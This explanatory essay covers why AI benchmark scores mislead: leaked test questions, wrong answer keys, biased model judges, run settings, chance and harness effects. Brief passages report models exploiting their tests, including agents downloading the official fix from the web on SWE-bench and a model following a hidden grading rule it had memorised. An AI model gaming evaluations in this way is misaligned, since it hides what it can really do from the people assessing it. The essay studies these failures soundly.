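Testers who can only put questions to a model can check whether it has seen them before by changing them. In one problem from GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, which makes 624 pages over 52 weeks. If testers change the problem to 4 pages and 3 friends, the correct answer becomes 1,248, and a model that still answers 624 reveals that it had seen the original. Testers can also change the names or add a remark that doesn't affect the answer. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers choose the changes before scoring and publish the scores on both the original and the changed questions.

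Changing a question without making it harder is difficult. Qin and colleagues reran an experiment with 89 coding tasks and slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are large for current models and may come partly from familiarity with the originals and partly from extra difficulty. The comparison cannot separate the two causes because it includes no humans or models unexposed to the originals.

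The evidence about Kimi is more specific. In a benchmark of computer tasks with hidden grading rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules it had never been given on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some of the matches could be good guesses. One hidden rule, for example, concerned the ranges of the four voices in a choral piece, which any harmony textbook gives. But Qin and colleagues also cite a report from the same month that is hard to explain by guessing. Researchers edited a task so that it contradicted the hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule.

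A model may have memorized a question's method of solution, which stays the same when the question is altered. The alternative is to write a new test of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, probably the most popular mathematics benchmark at the time, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8k problems as examples and had to produce one that took a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. After all the checks and a final step to match the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8k, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained, and these made up the new test, GSM1k.

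Harder problems could also lower scores, so Zhang and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They showed people four GSM8k problems and one new one and paid them for spotting the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two language models whose training data were all older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

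Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models scored lower, while the leading models of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops. The correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization of the exact text was probably only part of the reason.

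Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' good results. The developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that it no longer mattered whether they had seen the questions. The team leaned towards the second because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Models with a gap could still be capable, as Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

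The size of the test decides how much a gap can tell us. Suppose that a model gets 90% on 1,000 public questions and 84% on 1,000 matched new ones. The gap is 6 points, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in it, is

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a range from about 3 to 9 points. Luck in the choice of questions is therefore an unlikely explanation. If the new questions really are equally hard, exposure to the old ones (or to many like them) is the natural suspect, and 84% is the better estimate of what the model can do.

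If both tests had only 46 questions, like the Korean mathematics paper including all its electives, the same percentages would give an interval from about −8 to 20 points, and testers could not tell whether there was a gap. Most exams are too short for this kind of comparison unless testers combine several papers or many models.

### Questions newer than the model

Writing 1,205 good questions is expensive, but exam boards and competitions already write new ones every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects problems from mathematics competitions as soon as each competition ends and usually tests models on them within hours or days. A model released before the competition cannot have trained on the problems unless its developer silently updated it in those few days, which the team considers unlikely because training takes much longer. By late 2025 the team had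 tested over 50 models on 162 problems.

The researchers also used the new exams to check whether models had already seen the old ones. The AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, was not equally hard in 2024 and 2025, so they used human results to adjust for the difference. For example, a model that matched the cutoff for the top tenth of people in 2025 should also have scored at about the top-tenth cutoff in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than expected on the 2024 exam, and one scored about 40 points higher. On HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, the excess was much smaller, probably because the training data contained fewer copies of its problems.

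Some models in MathArena's ranking were released after the competitions they were tested on, so they could have seen the questions in training. GPT-5 came first with an average of 91.3% on four competitions held in the first half of 2025, but OpenAI released it that August. The MathArena team marks such cases on its website. A new exam can also contain old problems. A search found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 were already online in similar form, though most of these were easy and made little difference to the results.

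A model's training cutoff matters most when the questions are about events. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gave current models forecasting questions and separated those whose outcome was known before the model's training ended from those decided later. Accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on the earlier group. On the 94 questions decided after every model's training had ended, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. The two groups may also have differed in difficulty, but a correct answer is weak evidence of forecasting skill if the model had already read the outcome.

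Strong results on new questions are now common. 장 (2026) reports in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* that a former Google engineer gave seven models the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad just after the contest ended in July 2026. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all got full marks. Only 30 of 4,347 human contestants had done so in seven years. The models worked from versions of the problems in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check a proof. Human contestants get the problems in ordinary language, so the comparison isn't exact, but leaked answers can hardly explain the models' scores.

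### Two Korean entrance exams

The "2026" Korean university entrance exam is named for the year of admission, and candidates sat it on 13 November 2025. Its questions and answers had been public for ten months when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect 450 on it in September 2026. The model had no internet access during the test, but The Korea Times notes that it may still have seen the questions in training. The newspaper adds that rivals such as Claude Fable 5.1, which got 447.5, faced the same conditions. However, a model with more recent training data may have been trained on more copies of the exam and more discussion of it.

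The mathematics section of the same exam has been tested with much less risk that the models had already seen the questions. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) had seven people copy out all 46 questions as soon as the examiners released them, and began testing within two hours. The people who wrote the exam had spent about 40 days isolated without phones or internet, so an earlier leak is very unlikely. Some GPT-5 models scored 100, though only with certain combinations of language and input format, and three models from other companies scored above 97. OpenAI's models could therefore get full marks in mathematics before the questions could have entered their training data, so Astra presumably didn't need leaked answers for that part. The study did not test Korean, English or the other subjects, so the doubt about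 the full 450 remains.

Candidates sat the next exam on 19 November 2026, according to VietNamNet's *AI xử gọn đề thi đại học Hàn Quốc trong 5 phút*. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* describes how a reporter gave the exam to Claude Opus 5.5, which answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly. Anthropic had launched the model two months earlier, so these questions cannot have been in its training data at launch.

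But the reporter's test was looser in other respects. Claude converted the pages into images because the formulas were garbled, and by its own account it checked two probability questions with a short computer program. The article calls the comparison uncontrolled and doesn't mention any block on web search, although the examiners' answer key was available by the time the reporter marked the answers. The test therefore guarded against earlier exposure to the questions but not against a look-up during the exam, the reverse of the Astra test. A stronger test would give a paper from that week to a model without web access and record everything the model did.

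Other reports of the same week were even less precise. *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (김, 2026) reported that Claude got full marks on the Korean-language paper on the day of the exam, while ChatGPT got 76 points. The next day, 이데일리's *AI도 수능 봤다”…오픈AI·구글 450점 만점, 한국 AI 성적은?* (2026) reported perfect scores of 450 for models from OpenAI and Google on "this year's" exam. The scores are strong evidence if that means the paper from the day before, but they have the same weakness as Astra's if it means the "2026" paper.

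Even a perfectly run test on a new exam paper doesn't show how much practice raised the score. The Korean exam has a fixed layout and a syllabus that changes slowly, and years of old papers and cram-school exercises are available for training. Human candidates practise too, so the comparison with them still holds. But the score is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability, because a model may have learned the exam's usual patterns and still do badly on equally hard problems of an unfamiliar type. Testers could check this by adding such problems to the new paper.

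A model may also get answers from the wording of the exam. Two days before the November 2026 exam, 장 photographed one page of the previous year's Korean-language paper and gave it to Claude Opus 5.5 with web search turned off. The page had four questions about two poems and an essay, but the texts were on another page. Claude got all four right. Guessing among five options would do this about once in 625 attempts. Its stated explanation was that it had compared hints in the answer options, and it rated its confidence as low on three of the four. This is plausible, since the options quote from the poems. But the paper had been public for a year, and 장 acknowledges that the model may have memorized it. Giving Claude the new paper without the reading passages would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

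## Wrong answer keys and faulty marking

Precautions against leaked questions do not prevent marking errors. A model can answer a new question correctly and still lose the mark because the answer key lists the wrong option, the question has two defensible answers, or the marking software misreads the reply. Audits have found these faults in several of the best-known AI benchmarks, often enough to affect how the scores should be interpreted.

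### The ceiling on a score

Suppose that 6% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong. A model that knows every answer disagrees with the key on those questions and scores 94%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% earns 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3% from the sound questions. It can gain a little more on the others if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the option that the key wrongly names. With *e* for the share of wrong keys and *a* for the model's true accuracy,

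score = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − a)/3.

The second term adds only 0.1 points here, so the model scores about 89%.

If 6% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, a model that scores 97% must have chosen the wrongly keyed option on at least half of them, even if it got every other question right. Knowledge of the subject would have led it to a different option, so it has probably memorized the key. The score suggests memorization but doesn't prove it, because a model can share a common misconception with the person who wrote the key, and the 6% is usually an estimate.

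### Copying errors in MMLU

For several years the most popular exam-style benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including textbooks and exam papers. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-examine 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. The experts checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key gave that option. They found faults in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. After weighting each subject by its number of questions in MMLU, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

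Some faults arose in copying, so even an exam with a perfect official key can become a benchmark with wrong answers. For some questions, the source gives B and MMLU gives C. In college chemistry, software split long questions in the wrong place, so part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that candidates never see. In formal logic, one key lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although they are the same statement.

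Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. These faults made ten leading models of the time look much less knowledgeable than they were. The models scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults.

Gema and colleagues also stress that the rankings changed. One of Meta's Llama models rose from 16th to first in virology, but that is a smaller change than it seems. The model got 40 of the 43 sound questions right (93%), only one more than the models tied for fifth, and the second ranking covered only ten models, while the first covered more than 50. Bad answer keys can't explain GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% in human sexuality, because more than 80 of 100 questions would have to be faulty. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the way the software read GPT-4's answers.

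The 6.49% doesn't put a strict ceiling of 93.5% on MMLU scores, because it includes unclear questions on which a model can still guess what the examiner meant. The paper also found that some models did as well or better on the faulty questions in law and formal logic. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized the key, but the law results may have a simpler explanation. Many of the law questions are based on American law but don't name a jurisdiction, and a model that applies American law gets the mark.

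### Selecting hard questions also selects wrong keys

As models approached full marks on MMLU, researchers wrote harder tests. One of them, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. Contributors could submit a question only after several leading models had failed it. A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

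The effect can be large. Of some 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 (19%) passed. If, for illustration, 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, wrong keys would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or about 27%. Reviewers with graduate degrees then examined the surviving questions, but the organizers did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

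The American research lab FutureHouse checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. According to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the lab used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure in its title and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

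Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures. They had audited 300 questions before release, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then audited 300 more. Experts disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's result, which suggests that much of the dispute is about how many experts have to object. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed, a good reason not to rely on a lone dissenter.

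Their second argument is that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and are hard to confirm in the literature, so FutureHouse's method would be unfair to such questions. But if outside experts can't confirm an answer either, everyone who uses the test has to trust the contributor. The third argument is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, not a perfect one. This is reasonable if the question makes that clear.

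Even the organizers' figure is high. If every disagreement meant a wrong key, a perfect solver would score about 85%. With a sample of 300, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 19%. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the test, rewarded people for reporting errors until March 2025, and Phan and colleagues promised a second version with regular corrections.

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve, needed even more repairs. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs it with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June changed 135 of the original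 350 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338. The changed and dropped problems made up 42% of the original set.

A perfect solver could have scored above 58% on the old version, because some of the errors may not have affected the official answer. If only the fatal errors did, the highest possible score was closer to two thirds. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction and that the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores were therefore more misleading about how much mathematics the models could do than about which model was best.

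### Code tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks usually grade models with tests instead of an answer key. Tests are small programs that run the model's code and check what it does. The tasks in SWE-bench, published in 2023, come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The model must pass all the tests without seeing them. The projects' own programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that is equally good can fail.

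OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used to announce progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that found faults the review had missed. The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

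The auditors judged 59.4% of these tasks seriously flawed:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for things outside the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.
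- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

The auditors found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they examined, but they examined only the 138 that o3 often failed. Models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests, so such tasks are probably overrepresented in that group. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Those tasks probably have fairer tests, since o3 regularly passed them, but some of the tests may be too lenient, which an audit of failures can't detect.

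If nobody could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slowdown may have had more to do with the test than with the models. Some models had also solved tasks they should not have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 passed 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these check for a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained this setting around version 4.1.

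OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher then made the final decision that 200 were broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, counted 249 as broken. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents.

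The published shares, 27.4% and 34.1%, apply to the whole public set, because OpenAI divided by all 731 tasks rather than by the 286 flagged as suspicious. It counted the unflagged tasks as sound, so the true share is higher if the filter missed any flawed ones.

This audit also looked for faults that raise scores. Some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review put it at 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, the engineers' count leaves 24.7% that should be unfairly hard, which implies a maximum score of about 75%. The agents' count implies about 77%. The best models had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so they must have passed some of the supposedly unfair tests. They may have guessed the required names from the surrounding code or remembered the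 original repair, or the reviewers may have judged those tasks too harshly. OpenAI has an interest in the findings because its own models compete on these tests, but it also publicized faults that made its models look better, so it is unlikely that it only wanted to excuse their failures.

### Marking by a second language model

Comparing an answer directly with the key works when the answer is a letter or a number. On FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets no mark if the program runs for more than 30 seconds. Short written answers are harder to mark because the same answer can be worded in many ways, so test-makers often use another language model, called a *judge*, to mark them.

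For Humanity's Last Exam the judge was o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It received the question, the official answer and the reply. Phan and colleagues instructed it to pick out the final answer and decide whether it matched the official one, with a small margin for numerical problems, but not to solve the problem itself. In their sample judgment, the official answer is

cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n)))

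and the model's answer is

cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)).

The two are equal by a standard trigonometric identity, but a program that compared them character by character would mark the second wrong. The judge must apply some mathematics to recognize that they are equal, and it can make mistakes. It also can't correct a wrong key, because its instructions forbid it to argue for any other answer.

A judge's mistakes can push scores in either direction. If it rejects a share *f* of right answers and accepts a share *g* of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy *a* gets

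marked score = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g.

With *f* at 2% and *g* at 5%, a model that answers 20% of questions correctly scores 23.6%, and one that answers 90% correctly scores 88.7%. The same judge raises the weaker model's score and lowers the stronger one's. Marking mistakes can also affect which questions are included in a test. For Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o judged whether the models had failed each proposed question, so if it marked their correct answers wrong, an easy question could be accepted as a hard one.

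To find out how good a judge is, testers have people mark a sample of the same answers and compare the results. The plain rate of agreement can be misleading. If the judge and a person each accept 90% of answers, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them even if their decisions are unrelated. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

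An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. People sometimes disagree with each other too. When Gema and colleagues compared their annotators on whether an MMLU question was faulty, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.64 in human sexuality. A judge's kappa is therefore most informative when compared with the kappa between two human markers. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison, because a judge can agree well with people overall and still be biased against one model.

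Unfair marking is more likely when there is no answer key. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) cite earlier findings that judges give higher marks to answers from their own model family, and to answers with fake citations or a label calling them "refined". In their own pilot study, seven judges marked answers by three models to 58 questions, once without the model's name and once with it. The name made almost no difference on factual questions, but on political questions some judges gave certain models higher marks when they knew the name.

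This is weak evidence of bias. In the main results for subjective questions, two of the 18 pairs of judge and author pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one. The paper's formula for the gap also has the opposite sign from the one implied by its text. Still, hiding the model's name from the judge is easy, and the same precaution would have improved the marking of GPT-4's bar exam essays.

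## How test settings and chance change a score

Even with a correct answer key and reliable marking, a model can get different scores on the same test, all of them accurate. Testers may choose different settings, and the model's replies vary by chance even when the settings stay the same.

### The settings of a run

GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark, with 198 difficult science questions that have four options each. In an undated newsletter article about models of late 2025, Epoch AI compared four popular programs that run it. All four use the same questions but put different prompts around them. Two programs tell the model to think step by step, and two require a last line in a fixed format. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

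Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test had too few questions for the differences to be statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI reran the test with the same settings. The wording of the prompt made more difference to older models.

Some other settings matter more. *Reasoning effort* controls how much the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The *token limit* caps the length of the reply, including this working, and a model that reaches the cap before answering gets no mark. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, but several companies that offer the model allow fewer.

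The tester also decides which tools the model has, such as a code interpreter or web search. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified with web access. The model downloaded the official fix in 71% of the attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Testers often use downloadable models through one of the many companies that host them online, called *providers*, instead of running the models themselves. Epoch AI tested several models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to a chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers rejected requests that came too fast, and others returned empty or truncated replies. An intermediary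 did not pass the right reasoning setting to Amazon's service, so gpt-oss did equally well at all three reasoning levels.

For this experiment, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after up to three retries. Epoch AI normally clears up such errors before it publishes a score, so the worst figures show what can happen in a careless run. Providers usually fix their bugs over time, so scores are least reliable in the first days after a release, when most people want them.

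### One attempt or several

Testers can also let the model try each question more than once. The usual measure, *pass@1*, is the chance that a single attempt is correct, which is ordinary accuracy. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with 60% accuracy has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of failing five times in a row, so its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is 99%. The chance that all five succeed is under 8%. pass@5 is a sensible measure when there is a way to identify the correct attempt, such as running tests on a computer program. In an exam, it would mean submitting five papers and being marked on the best answer to each question.

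*Majority voting* doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The model answers the question several times, and the tester submits the most common answer. With five attempts at 60%, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If the wrong attempts disagree with each other, two right ones can be enough, and the result is somewhat better than 68%.

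These calculations assume that every question is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that it has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Its accuracy is still 60%, but the other two figures change:

| Measure | 60% chance on every question | 90% on half, 30% on half |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 99% | 92% |
| At least three of five right | 68% | 58% |

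Voting now lowers the score slightly, because it makes the model's most common answer to each question even more likely. It raises the 90% to 99% and lowers the 30% to 16%. In the extreme case, where the model always gets the same 60% of questions right, extra attempts don't change any of the three figures.

Some product announcements also include results from several attempts. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. If the attempts were independent, the model's average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as about 70%, if all the tasks were equally hard for it, or as high as 99.2%, if it always solved the same ones.

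### How much of a score is luck

For a test with *n* questions and a share *p* of correct answers, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198) = 0.025, or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 80% to 90%. If a rival model scores 87%, its 2-point lead amounts to about four questions and is weak evidence that it is the better model.

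Because both models answer the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the rival got 12 of these right and the first model got 8. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 questions would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses of a fair coin split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time, so the rival's lead could still easily be due to chance.

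Repeating the run reduces only the error that comes from the model's inconsistency. In the example with 90% and 30% questions, the standard error on a 198-question test would be 3.5 points for one run and 2.1 points for the average of a great many runs. Testers need more questions to get below 2.1 points.

Chance can change scores considerably on tasks with many steps, such as the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. *Agents*, models that use tools to carry out such tasks, can go right or wrong early and then continue along very different paths. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent set-ups on that benchmark. The gap between a set-up's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text.

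Even with the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points, presumably because tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in office software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another.

A developer who wants to show that a new agent is 2 points better than the old one needs about 9 runs, and about 36 for a 1-point gain, according to a calculation cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). These numbers match the textbook formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold,

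runs of each agent ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²,

with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points and a difference *d* of 2 or 1 points. Many announcements rest on one run.

If developers publish the best of several runs, chance tends to raise the score instead of averaging out. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of six runs with the same settings will be about 1.9 points above the model's true average.

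### How much the harness matters

The *harness* is the software around the model. For a multiple-choice test, it mostly sends the question and reads the letter the model chose. For an agent, it supplies the instructions and tools, returns the tools' results to the model, shortens the conversation when it gets too long, and determines when the run ends.

Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, the coding product of the model's developer, Anthropic. These gaps are several times larger than the 2 to 4 point gains that researchers often present as meaningful advances.

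The harness can even change which model scores higher. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but only 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart. GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. Claude therefore beat GLM by almost 14 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 8 in Codex.

Liu and Han object that most comparisons of harnesses run each combination of model and harness only once, so nobody can tell how much of the gap would have appeared if the harness had stayed the same. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three widely used harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same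 model in the same harness.

None of the three harnesses was consistently best. Four of the models took a larger set of 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on that set, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points. The four models' average scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart.

Liu and Han did find some large effects, but only for particular pairs of model and harness. On the larger set, one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its replies kept hitting the length cap, and OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. This result is less certain, because with 45 tasks even a true difference of a dozen points would be significant only about half the time.

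*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness had a small average effect. Across 642 tasks and three models, the task explained 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. These percentages understate the importance of both the model and the harness because they describe single attempts, where the difficulty of the task matters much more. If about half of all attempts succeed, 2.7% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points between the models' scores, and 0.3% to nearly 3 points between harnesses. A 3-point effect is small compared with the gap between a strong and a weak model, but it can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

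*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 AI research tasks and found that the harness mainly affected consistency. Changing the harness hardly changed a model's best score from three attempts. It changed the average of the three a little more, especially for a Kimi model. The models' ranking stayed the same throughout.

Some harnesses also shift models' relative scores more than others do. *ShellBench* (2026) compared eleven models in five harnesses. Scores in OpenClaw typically deviated by 1.4 points from each model's average across all five, compared with 4.7 points in Claude Code, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average. GPT-6 Astra in one harness and Claude Fable 5.2 in another tied for the top score of 65.3%, so the top score doesn't show which model is better.

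Noise alone probably doesn't explain the 11- and 15-point differences that Epoch AI reported, since ten reruns on the same benchmark varied by at most 6 points. But readers can't correct for the harness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the same harness can raise one model's score and lower another's.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the model needs on each level compared with the median for the human testers who completed it, so 60% does not simply mean that the model solved 60% of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, recruited about 500 members of the public for these tests.

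On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. The Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing the conversation. With Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this *compaction*).

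| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the effort level is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

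ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. These figures match two rows of the table. OpenAI may have switched from the maximum setting to the one with the highest score. That result is legitimate, but choosing the highest of six scores also favors a lucky run.

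OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the large gap between harnesses in July, using the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

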